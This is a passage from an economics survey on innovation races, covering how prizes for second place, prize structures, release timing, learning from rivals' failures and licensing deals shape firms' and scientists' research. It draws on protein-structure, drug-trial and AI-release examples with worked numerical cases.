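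Medicines provide examples of both kinds of payoff. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) compares ordinary drugs, which other firms can copy cheaply unless patents stop them, with vaccines. Vaccines are made from living micro-organisms, and rivals cannot work out the details of the production process from the final product. A second supplier has to catch up with the leader's research and manufacturing and pay for its own clinical trials. Second place in vaccines therefore pays mainly firms that have kept up their own expertise, while a generic drug maker can enter without having taken part in the race.

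### Dividing a prize

A contest organiser can choose how much second place pays. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the best two competitors and proposed a ratio of three to one. He did not say what the organiser was trying to achieve. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) assumes that the organiser wants to maximise total effort. In its model, each contestant knows their own ability but not the others', and the prizes go to those who make the most effort.

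A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the ablest. A second prize encourages contestants of middling and low ability, who are more likely to come second than first, but the ablest work less because they now lose less by missing the first prize. If costs rise in proportion to effort, or more slowly, the organiser should put all the money into one prize, whatever the spread of abilities. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, several prizes may be better, because contestants who were doing little will add more effort than the hard-working ones give up.

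Moldovanu and Sela work through a case with three contestants whose costs rise with the square of effort. Total effort is highest when about 63 per cent of the prize money goes to first place and 37 per cent to second. By their formulas, this split produces about 4 per cent more total effort than a single prize. The ablest possible contestant works about a quarter less than under a single prize, while one in the middle of the ability range works 14 per cent more. If costs were proportional to effort, the same split would cut total effort by about 11 per cent.

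They require at least three contestants, and the reason matters for races between two firms. With only two, each gets at least the second prize just for entering, so only the gap between the prizes motivates them. A 63–37 split between two contestants gives them no more reason to work than a single prize of 26.

Other features of a contest, such as the freedom to choose risks that Kim and colleagues studied, can again favour a single prize. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, by Graff Zivin and Lyons, reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company in which a winner-takes-all prize produced significantly more novel ideas than the same money shared among the ten best entries. The best way to divide a prize also depends on what contestants know about each other. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) shows that if the organiser announces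 every success as soon as it happens, giving the whole prize to the winner makes an innovation most likely. An organiser who changes both the division of the prize and the announcements can sometimes do better.

### Prizes for meeting a standard

Some organisers pay only for results above a fixed level. The Netflix Prize, launched in 2006, required an algorithm at least 10 per cent more accurate than the company's own at predicting how users would rate films. In a 2004 race for driverless cars run by DARPA, an American defence agency, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles of a 142-mile course, so no team won the prize.

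Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, study how to divide a prize when only contestants who meet such a threshold can win. Performance in their model is effort plus luck. If luck follows a bell curve or another familiar distribution, the whole prize should go to the best performer who meets the threshold. If luck is heavy-tailed, so that a few contestants do extremely well by chance, the organiser should give an equal share to everyone who meets it. When a lucky outlier is likely to win, a little more effort seldom changes who comes first, but it can still decide whether a contestant meets the threshold.

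Under equal shares, contestants no longer compete with each other, and each in effect works for a personal bonus. The contestants in this model start level, so it does not describe a laggard directly. But because a rival's success cannot take the bonus away, a contestant who falls behind has as much reason to finish as before, though no reason to finish first.

### When imitation turns a race into a wait

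Doraszelski's waiting game begins when the second-place payoff is larger than the value of a firm's own position in the race. In the worked example with one stage left, this happens when second place pays more than about 64 per cent of the prize. Two tied firms then work more slowly than would be best for them jointly, whereas below that share they work faster than would be best.

Some legal scholars and economists have argued that a later inventor who independently makes a patented discovery should be allowed to share the market, since competition would lower prices. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, reply that sharing may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage firms to spend money duplicating an existing discovery. In their model, which includes both effects, giving the whole market to the first inventor is better in a broad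 set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

Billette de Villemeur and colleagues study two firms that already know how to make a product and must decide when to launch it in a growing but uncertain market. The first to launch and the imitator pay different fixed costs. If imitation is expensive, both firms want to be first and launch earlier than is best for them. If it is cheap, both want to be second and launch too late.

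The firms' combined value is highest at the imitation cost that makes first and second place worth the same. Suppose that interest is 10 per cent a year, demand grows by 3 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, and each firm earns 40 per cent of the monopoly profit once both are selling. Under the paper's formulas, this imitation cost is then 64 per cent of the innovator's cost. The firms wait if imitation costs less than that and race if it costs more.

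A firm can also change how much its rival loses by coming second. The innovator may make its product harder to copy, sell the imitator a licence, or pay it to delay. Each raises the value of being first, which makes a race more likely.

*When should a winner take all, or pay some?* (2016), by the same economists, concludes that free imitation is never best for society in this model. Their later paper, *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (2019), finds that the right level of protection depends on the market. Where demand grows quickly and unpredictably, firms wait anyway, and the law need only keep the cost of imitation above a minimum. Where demand grows more slowly and steadily, protection should be strong enough to cause a race if firms would otherwise imitate more than is good for society.

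### Scientists who come second

Data on what losers receive are scarce because beaten firms and researchers often abandon their projects without leaving a record. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biology, where such records survive. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears or, if no paper does, for a year.

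Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of the structures became public. These races involved about 5 per cent of all projects. The team whose structure came out first won, and the other was "scooped". In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a protein complex a week before a team in Leiden. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

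The losing teams had already finished, so the comparison separates the reward for being first from any difference in how much work the teams did. The order was not quite random. Winners came from leading universities slightly more often, and their records predicted about 6 per cent more citations. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

The penalty for losing was moderate. About 88 per cent of winning projects were published, and the rate for scooped projects was 2.6 percentage points lower. Scooped projects were also about 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, which gave the losing paper about 44 per cent of the pair's citations. Most of the citation gap came from differences in where the papers were published. Among races in which both papers reached a ranked journal, the gap was 16 per cent,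 and it shrank to 4 per cent when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal.

Losers' citations also depended on who lost and by how much. Papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, it received only 46 per cent of the citations, so the prominent laboratory's paper was cited more despite coming second. After being scooped, scientists early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16 per cent fewer for experienced scientists.

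These losers could no longer choose whether to race, so we can learn little about effort from their results. Hill and Stein also examined 1,778 projects whose teams had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. They added more structures, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used a technique that builds on an existing model, which the winner had just supplied. Their citation gap was 28 per cent. The sample contains only teams that eventually deposited something, so we cannot tell from it how many laggards quit.

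Scientists expected second place to bring much smaller rewards than it did. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, roughly 9 per cent of those they contacted, about a promising finished project.

| | Survey answers | All races in the data | Races most like the survey's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
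| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Such beliefs could make teams compete much harder than the rewards justify. If citations were the whole prize in the one-stage worked example, two teams that expected the loser to get 41 citations for every 100 the winner got would each work at a rate of 0.469. If they expected 79, the measured figure, they would each work at 0.297. Hill and Stein suggest that better information would ease scientists' fears, and some journals have increased the reward for second place. *PLoS Biology*, for example, formally considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, partly because rushing to be first can lower the quality of the work.

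## Speed against quality

In most of the races above, a discovery is either made or not. Real products and papers vary in quality, so whoever works on one has to decide when to release it. Another month of work improves the result but gives a rival another month to release first. In several models, a firm that is ahead spends little of its lead on improvement, even though it seems to have time to spare.

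### Launching before the rival does

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. The first adopter earns extra profit until its rival follows. If one firm planned to adopt on the date that suited it best, its rival could do better by adopting just before then, so the firm would have to move earlier still. The first adoption date gets earlier until going first is worth no more than going second, a result economists call rent equalisation.

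The same thing can happen with a product that improves as firms develop it. Suppose two firms can each raise a product's quality by one unit a year at no cost, each can launch only once, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm alone on the market earns 1 a year for each unit of quality. When both sell, the better product earns 0.5 a year for each unit of the quality gap, and the poorer one earns 0.1. The second firm then does best to launch ten years after the first.

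A firm that did not fear preemption would launch first after 9.4 years. Its position would be worth 24.6 and its rival's 7.2, so the rival would rather go first. Each firm's incentive to launch before the other moves the first launch up to 2.3 years, when going first and going second are both worth 14.6.

The result depends on the firms being free to change their plans. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1981 that firms that fix their adoption dates in advance adopt at different times. If the two firms in the example could commit to launch dates in advance, one would launch after 6.0 years, with a position worth 22.8, and the other after 16.0 years, with a position worth 10.1. Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, compares the cases with and without commitment for products that improve over time, and also covers the case in which only one firm can commit.

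Fudenberg and Tirole also found limits to rent equalisation, which need not hold with more than two firms. If going first brings only a small gain, two firms may both adopt late, which is the best outcome for them jointly.

### When the later product earns more

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) showed in *Better Late than Early* that the race can disappear when firms can improve a product before launching it. In their model, one firm may launch a basic product on the date that suits it best, while the other keeps developing and later sells a better one. The later firm earns more over its lifetime.

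This happens in the example if the better product earns 2 a year for each unit of the gap and the poorer one earns 0.2. One firm launches after 8.8 years and the other launches ten years later. The early position is worth 26.1 and the late one 30.4, so the early firm would rather be late, but it cannot make its rival go first. The rival is willing to wait until 10.5 years have passed, and by then launching would be worth only 25.8.

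In this example, firms race if the better product earns less than about 1.72 for each unit of the gap, and otherwise one of them waits. Dutta and colleagues connect these earnings to how much customers differ in their concern for quality. If some care much more than others, a basic product and an advanced one can sell side by side without a price war. Preemption is more likely if the first seller locks customers in or the second takes a long time to catch up.

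The conditions for waiting can be strict. In Dutta and colleagues' example market, their formulas imply that waiting occurs only if the least demanding customer values quality less than about 3.4 per cent as much as the most demanding one does. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, found an advantage to going second in a wider range of cases. It appears at any research cost when the innovation is a cheaper production process, and at high research costs when it is a new product. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* finds that if profits can jump, or rise and fall several times, as the launch date changes, the same market can have several equilibria, some with joint adoption and others in which the later firm does better.

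### What a head start buys

Dutta and colleagues assume that firms start with equal quality. The table adds a case in which one firm starts two units ahead, the equivalent of two years' work.

| Reward for the better product | Starting positions | First to launch | First launch (years) | Second launch (years) | Value to first | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.5 per unit) | Level | Either | 2.3 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
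| Small (0.5 per unit) | One firm two years ahead | Leader | 1.9 | 13.9 | 25.1 | 12.4 |
| Large (2 per unit) | Level | Either | 8.8 | 18.8 | 26.1 | 30.4 |
| Large (2 per unit) | One firm two years ahead | Laggard | 8.4 | 16.4 | 23.9 | 38.9 |

When the reward for quality is small, the leader launches slightly earlier than evenly matched firms would. The laggard would need longer to build a much better product, so it is more willing to launch first, and the leader has to launch before it does. The leader's product has a quality of 3.9, compared with 2.3 for evenly matched firms, so customers get most of the benefit of the head start as higher quality. But the leader would have waited 7.6 years to launch if there had been no risk of the laggard launching first.

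When the reward is large, the leader uses its advantage to wait. The laggard gains less from waiting because it would take longer to overtake the leader's product, so it launches first. The leader then develops its product for another eight years and sells the better one.

An established firm may not be able to wait in this way. Dutta and colleagues consider an incumbent whose old profits disappear when anyone launches the new product. The incumbent would like to launch late, and the newcomer knows this. If the newcomer lets its own best launch date pass, the incumbent can conclude that the newcomer plans to launch second, and the incumbent's best response is then to launch first with the poorer product. If the old profits are large enough, however, this argument fails and the newcomer launches first.

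Leaders may also have to preempt repeatedly. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied a series of new technologies in a market where two firms compete fiercely on price. In their model, one firm adopts each one and keeps its lead permanently, but it adopts so early that the discounted value of its profits is zero. Riordan and Salant note that this result need not hold when competition is less intense.

### Setting a performance target

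In 1996 Morris Cohen, Jehoshua Eliashberg and Teck-Hua Ho studied the same choice as a problem for managers. A firm has a limited period to sell a new generation of its product, and a higher performance target takes longer to reach, which leaves less time for selling. They found that when a firm learns to develop products faster, it always makes a better product but does not always launch it sooner.

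Suppose a market lasts five years and is worth 100 a year. A firm's current product and its rival's both have a quality of 1, and each year of development adds 1 to the quality of the firm's next product. Each firm's share of the market equals its share of the total quality on sale, and the firm sells its old product until the new one is ready. The firm does best by launching after 1.7 years, which adds 76 to its profits. Launching a small improvement after three months adds only 26. If launching cost 30, the early launch would lose 4, while the later one would still gain 46.

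If development became twice as fast, the best time to launch would be after 1.4 years, with a quality of 3.9 instead of 2.7. A firm that used all its extra speed to reach the old quality sooner would gain 96, compared with 105 at the best launch time. Launching a small improvement early makes more sense when the selling period is short. If that period lasted one year, the best time to launch would be after about five months.

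A firm with a strong market position gains less from raising quality. If the rival's product had a quality of only 0.25, the firm would already hold 80 per cent of the market. The new product would then add 38 instead of 76, and the firm would launch it slightly sooner, after 1.5 years. The example leaves out any reaction by the rival.

### Ideas that mature in secret

In these models, each firm can see whether its rival has launched, but scientists often do not know whether anyone else is working on their problem. In 2017, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti modelled researchers who improve an idea by working on it for longer but risk losing all the credit if someone else publishes first. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) extended this approach by giving the runner-up some credit and letting scientists choose their projects.

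In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist should keep working on a project as long as another month raises its value by a larger percentage than the expected loss from waiting. That loss is the month's interest plus the chance of being beaten that month multiplied by the share of credit the scientist would then lose.

For example, suppose a project reaches 63 per cent of its full quality in a year, and each further year closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a scientist with no rival would work for 2.4 years and reach 91 per cent of full quality. Now suppose a rival is certainly at work and started at some unknown time within a year of the scientist's start. If the winner takes all the credit, each works for only eight months and reaches 48 per cent. If the runner-up gets half as much credit as the winner, each works for 1.2 years and reaches 70 per cent.

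In Hill and Stein's model, scientists try harder to start a project that promises many citations, so each expects more competition and finishes sooner. The model therefore predicts that the most promising projects will have the worst execution.

It also implies that a lead does not help a scientist who does not know about it. In the winner-takes-all example, the scientist stops after eight months. If they learned that the rival had started a year later and would also stop after eight months, they could work for almost 20 months, still win, and reach 81 per cent.

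### Rushed protein structures

Hill and Stein tested these predictions on the Protein Data Bank, the archive they also used to study scooped scientists. Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein.

To measure a project's potential, they predicted how its paper would rank in citations over three years, using only facts that scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains about 18 per cent of the variation in actual citation rank. They measured working time from the date a team collected its X-ray data to the date it deposited the structure, which leaves out the slow task of growing the protein crystals.

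The archive calculates or checks three measures of quality for every structure, so scientists cannot inflate them:

- resolution, the smallest detail visible in the X-ray data;
- R-free, which tests how well the model fits data that the team set aside while building it;
- the share of the protein's building blocks that the model places at implausible angles.

Hill and Stein combined these into one index of potential, then compared projects at the 90th percentile with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race with another team, up from about 6 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, but at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower.

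Adjusting for the size of the structure, in case promising proteins are harder to study, reduced the quality gap by only about 10 per cent. The gap also appeared among projects by the same senior scientist, though the difference in working time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map many kinds of protein, provide a better check. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams, so they have less reason to race. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply than for other teams. Any hidden difficulty in promising proteins should affect both kinds of team, so Hill and Stein attribute the difference between them to competition.

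| Comparison | Working time | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary teams | About 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human against other proteins, which have a 3.3-point lower chance of a race | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may feel some competition too. The last row relies on the hard-to-prove assumption that human proteins differ in quality only because they attract more rivals.

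They also ran a survey experiment. Structural biologists who imagined a project bound for a top journal put the chance of a competitor at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a project bound for a mid-ranking one. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that a rival was very unlikely, but they planned only 3.4 per cent fewer quality checks. Answers from 8,237 researchers in several fields were mostly similar, although a project's potential affected expected competition most in structural biology.

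Lower quality can make a structure unsuitable for designing a drug around the protein, which requires a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35 per cent of the ordinary teams' structures missed this mark. Other scientists later deposited better versions, which closed about three-quarters of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of costs per structure. These estimates cover only research costs and leave out the benefit of having a rough structure sooner.

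### Releasing a product before testing it

A rushed product may be dangerous as well as poor. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) models two AI developers that each choose whether to release a system now or test it first. One period after release, it becomes clear whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. Testing before release may miss a fault. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives, provided its system proves safe.

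Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it 5 in liability. Over two periods, the monopolist would earn a total of 0.6 on average by releasing immediately and 0.8 by testing for the first period, if the test never missed a fault.

Now suppose the first firm has a rival whose system is safe exactly when its own is, and that a firm that releases before its rival keeps 80 per cent of the market. If both firms test, each expects 0.40. If one releases early while the other tests, it expects 0.44 and the other 0.16. If both release early, they share the first period's profits and liabilities, and each expects 0.30. Both therefore release early, although each would do better if both tested.

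If an early releaser kept only 70 per cent, there would be two equilibria, one in which both firms test and one in which both release. In the second, each firm would release only because it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

The opposite problem arises when tests are poor. Suppose testing reveals nothing and liability is 7.5. Releasing the systems would earn the two firms 0.10 in total, because they could sell safely in the second period if nothing went wrong. But a firm that released alone would expect to lose 0.06, and if its rival released, it would prefer to wait and learn from the result, so neither firm releases. Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of danger rises, markets move from releasing too early to releasing too little, and then to correctly releasing nothing.

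Firms are also more likely to release early when their systems are similar, because an early releaser's advantage only matters if its rival's system also turns out to be safe.

Liability can correct part of the problem. A monopolist that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious, because some of the benefits would go to consumers. If consumers gain as much as the firm earns, the right liability is half the total harm. With two firms, this rule aligns their joint interests with society's but does not stop them from racing each other. Choi and colleagues suggest that regulators may then need to control risky releases directly.

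Their two firms start level, but the example also shows how long a lead a firm needs before it will test. Suppose the rival cannot release in the first period but can in the second. The leader expects 0.44 from releasing early and 0.40 from testing, so it does not test. It tests only if the rival will also be absent from the second period, when testing is worth 0.8 and early release 0.6. The leader therefore needs time to run the test and profit from the tested product before its rival arrives.

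## Races toward a goal that may be unreachable

The models so far assume that research will succeed if a firm keeps at it long enough. Many real projects aim at something that may be impossible, such as a cure based on a theory of the disease that may be wrong. Firms in such a race learn from their own failures and from their rivals' results. A rival's success is a threat, but it also shows that the goal can be reached.

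### When to stop trying

Suppose a project is feasible with probability p, and a feasible project succeeds at a constant rate h. After time t without success, the chance that the project is feasible falls to

p·e^(−ht) / (p·e^(−ht) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the project is feasible but has not succeeded yet. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the project was impossible from the start.

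Suppose a laboratory starts out 80 per cent sure that its project is feasible, and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. After one year of failure the laboratory should be 71 per cent sure, after two years 60 per cent and after three years 47 per cent.

Another month of research pays as long as the prize multiplied by the expected success rate exceeds the cost. Here, 100 × 0.5 × belief must exceed 20, so the laboratory should quit when its belief that the goal is reachable falls to 40 per cent, after about 3.6 years. It gains nothing by waiting for better news, because only a success would raise its belief. Under this rule, it has a 67 per cent chance of making the discovery and a 13 per cent chance of abandoning a project that could have worked.

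If two identical laboratories work on the project, each also learns from the other's lack of success. Their belief that the goal is reachable falls twice as fast, and both quit after 1.8 years. Together they do as much research as the lone laboratory in half the time, so their joint chance of success is the same.

Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, found that firms able to vary their effort grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they cut their research and may then leave the race. For a given belief about whether the goal is reachable, each firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde's race. But the number of rivals also affects how quickly beliefs change, so a firm with many competitors may work harder than a firm with few at some dates and less hard at others.

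### When a rival's success is good news

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied a race with an intermediate stage of unknown difficulty. When a rival completes that stage, the other firm falls behind and is less likely to win. But it also learns that the stage may be easier than it feared, which gives it more reason to think it can complete the stage too.

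The table extends the worked example of Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race to the case where the first discovery may be impossible. A firm learns at once if its rival makes that discovery. The success rates for a firm's effort apply only if the discovery is possible.

| Belief that the first stage is feasible | Success rate while level | Laggard's rate after its rival succeeds | Value while level | Laggard's value after its rival succeeds |
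|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.352 | 0.249 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.184 | 0.249 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 0.115 | 0.249 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

In the first row the laggard slows down, which is the ordinary discouragement effect. In the second row the rival's breakthrough leaves the laggard worse off, but it works harder because its research is no longer likely to be wasted. In the third row the breakthrough leaves the laggard better off. In this example the laggard speeds up if the firms' earlier belief that the goal was reachable was below about 70 per cent, and is better off if it was below about 42 per cent.

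The discouragement effect therefore depends on what the laggard believed before it fell behind. The leader's progress can encourage the laggard only by revealing that the stage is feasible. Once everyone knows this, further progress by the leader can only discourage the laggard. In the earlier example with fixed costs, the laggard still closes even though it now knows that the stage is feasible.

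Choi suggested that the model might explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation. In the third row, if the leader could hide its breakthrough and the laggard carried on at 0.115, the leader's position would be worth about 58 instead of 53. Secrecy would also make a pause safer, because the laggard would have at most an 11 per cent chance of catching up during a one-year pause, compared with 22 per cent if it knew about the breakthrough.

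### When a rival's exit is bad news

In the preemption models, a laggard's exit is good for the leader, but it can also be a sign that the goal is unreachable. Moscarini and Squintani (2010) studied two firms that each start with private evidence about whether a project is promising, in *Competitive experimentation with private information*. Each firm pays a constant cost to stay in the race, cannot return after quitting, and sees only whether its rival is still in the race and whether anyone has won.

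A firm with better evidence that the goal is reachable plans to stay in the race longer. As long as the rival stays, the firm can infer that the rival's evidence was at least good enough to keep it in the race this long. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the rival's evidence was only just that good. The firm's estimate of the chance of success drops suddenly, and if the firm was already close to quitting, it leaves at once and regrets not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

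In an example based on the paper's formulas, two firms each pay 20 a month to pursue a prize of 100, so a firm should stay in the race only while it expects a success rate of at least 0.2 a month. The true rate is unknown and averages 0.5 a month across projects of this kind. Before the race, each firm secretly runs a pilot experiment that succeeds at the same unknown rate. One firm's pilot takes three months and the other's takes four.

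If the firms shared these results, both would quit after 3.0 months. If they keep the results secret, the firm with the slower pilot quits after 3.7 months, because until then it thinks its rival's pilot may have gone well. The other firm had planned to stay for 4.4 months, but when its rival leaves, it lowers its expected success rate from about 0.21 to 0.18 a month and leaves too. Each firm has paid for about three weeks of research that it would have skipped if it had known the other's results.

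A firm can also make the opposite mistake, quitting because its own evidence is poor and then seeing its rival carry on for a long time with better evidence. In a 2007 version of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani found that such early exits can lead to too little research overall if society values an early discovery enough.

If all the evidence were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times, the less efficient one first. Moscarini and Squintani therefore propose near-simultaneous exit by unequal firms as a sign of private information. They mention the "fifth-generation" computers of the 1980s, which were meant to use massive parallel processing. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community took up the idea in the mid-1980s and dropped it in the early 1990s. That case is weak evidence for the survivor's curse, though, because everyone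 could see that the few machines built had failed commercially.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the race to launch first unravels to an early date because each firm knows when its rival could profitably move. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, let firms improve their innovations in secret before patenting them. A firm then doesn't know whether its rival is ready to patent, so it is less afraid of being beaten and the race no longer unravels. Secrecy therefore delays the release of new technology. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that if results leak easily, firms may become more afraid of being beaten and rush to patent smaller advances.

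An earlier draft of *Preemption Games with Private Information* found that stronger patent rights need not make firms disclose more, and that firms tend to waste money on duplicate research early in a race and to preempt each other later. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, studied rivals that enter the race at secret times and likewise concluded that private information tends to reduce how much of the prize firms use up in competing.

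A firm with an intermediate result can also choose when to reveal it. In Song and Zhao (2018), *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, two firms work on a first stage that may be impossible. A firm that solves it can publish the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. It can instead stay silent and work on the second stage alone, but the rival may also solve the first stage and take half the reward. Neither firm can see whether the other has quit.

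Song and Zhao find a single symmetric equilibrium:

- A firm that solves the first stage early publishes the solution at once, because its rival will be trying for a long time yet and may well solve it too.
- A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because its rival is close to giving up and publication would keep it in the race.
- A firm that has still not solved it after a certain date quits.

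In Choi's model, the laggard always learns of its rival's success. Here, it learns nothing if the success comes late, and it may quit a feasible project that its rival has already half finished.

Song and Zhao also compare two firms with one, in a numerical example where the chance of feasibility is 80 per cent and research is expensive. A lone firm would try for 0.693 units of time, while two rivals would each quit after 0.294, for a combined 0.588. The chance that anyone solves the first stage is 36 per cent with two firms and 40 per cent with one. Each rival quits early partly because it fears that the other has already solved the stage in secret. If research costs a quarter as much, the chance of success is higher with two firms than with one, but by less than half a percentage point.

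Song and Zhao conclude that a government that badly needs a result may do better to hire one firm than to run a competition. This holds only if speed doesn't matter, because two competing firms finish their attempts in less than half the time. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) reaches a related result for another two-stage race with an uncertain project. Firms may do too much research when the product's value is fairly low and stop too soon when it is high.

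In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek considers firms that can prove they have made a first breakthrough without revealing how. Announcing the breakthrough discourages a rival that has not made it and speeds up one that has. As time passes, a firm becomes more confident that its rival has made it too, so it has less reason to announce its own. In both models, a firm is more likely to reveal a breakthrough that comes early in the race.

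### Failed drug trials

Drug companies must disclose much about their trials, so economists can check whether firms react to news about feasibility. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed about 10,600 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, and about 16 per cent of the drugs that enter it reach approval.

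Krieger sorted rivals by disease and by biological target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. When a rival in the same disease fails, it leaves more of the market to the others, but if it shared their target, its failure also suggests that the whole approach may not work. He then compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no such recent news.

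| Rival whose project failed | Change in the rate at which firms ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same target | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same target | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different target | No clear change |

Krieger found no effect when he grouped all failures together, because failures in the same disease with a different target are by far the most common. Failures by the most similar rivals had almost all their effect within six months of the news. Firms end about 1.2 per cent of projects in an average quarter, so even a doubling of that rate leaves the great majority running.

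A typical case occurred in 2018, after the period covered by Krieger's data. Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacodastat's failure, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of a different IDO drug.

Two drugs with the same target might also fail separately at about the same time, which would look like one firm learning from the other. Krieger found no rise in exits in the months before a rival's announcement. Results were also similar for projects that were probably too early in phase II to have finished a trial of their own. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although the firms' internal results remain private.

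Both leaders and laggards reacted when a rival failed. Krieger compared firms that entered phase II before the failed rival, at about the same time, and after it. All three groups responded in similar ways to failures on the same target, and the response was largest among the leaders, even though they were a year or two ahead. But projects that had reached phase III did not react to phase II failures, apparently because they had already completed that stage.

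The competitive effect appeared only in diseases with few competing firms. There, firms were less likely to quit after a rival with a different target failed, as expected if the failure gave them a better chance of a near-monopoly.

Having many rivals on the same target may also encourage firms to try riskier projects, since each rival's trial helps test the idea. Projects with more than five such rivals had a 24 per cent higher exit rate throughout phase II, which fits this explanation. Krieger warns that firms may crowd into the same approach and then all abandon it, when society would gain more from a variety of experiments.

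If rivals' results are so informative, a firm might prefer to let others go first. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti describe this as a tension between acting quickly and waiting to gather information. Krieger thinks drug companies seldom wait, because trials are slow and patents run out in the meantime. In other industries, firms may lose less by waiting. Jaske's *Dynamic Models of Innovation and Learning* (2023) quotes a mobile-phone maker from a study of the German market between 2004 and 2008: "The longer we wait, the easier it is for us to gauge success."

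Krieger estimates that without news of rivals' failures, firms would have ended about 5 per cent fewer projects and kept others going for longer, at a cost of more than $2 billion. The estimate assumes that firms would have started the same projects either way, and it does not show how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

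## Licensing, joint ventures and buyouts that end a race

Two racing firms nearly always have something to bargain over. In the one-stage worked example, the firms' combined value is about 61 if they race and about 73 if they run both laboratories at the pace that maximizes that value. An agreement to stop racing is therefore worth about 12 for them to share.

A common rule in bargaining theory gives each side what it would have without a deal, plus half of the gain. Under this rule, two level firms would get 36.5 each instead of 30.4. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, when the leader is one stage ahead, its position is worth 53.1 and the laggard's is worth 5.5. If the leader buys the laggard and both laboratories work on the last stage, the combined value rises from 58.6 to 73.0. Under the bargaining rule, the laggard would sell for about 12.7. If each laboratory also had a fixed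 cost of 4 a year, the laggard would close if there were no deal, and it could expect to sell for only about 3.

The table compares the deals open to these two firms once one of them has finished the first stage.

| Deal | Combined value | Average wait for the discovery | Combined value, fixed cost of 4 | Average wait, fixed cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 1.6 years | 56.1 | 2.3 years |
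| Leader licenses its result to the laggard | 60.8 | 0.7 years | 54.4 | 0.7 years |
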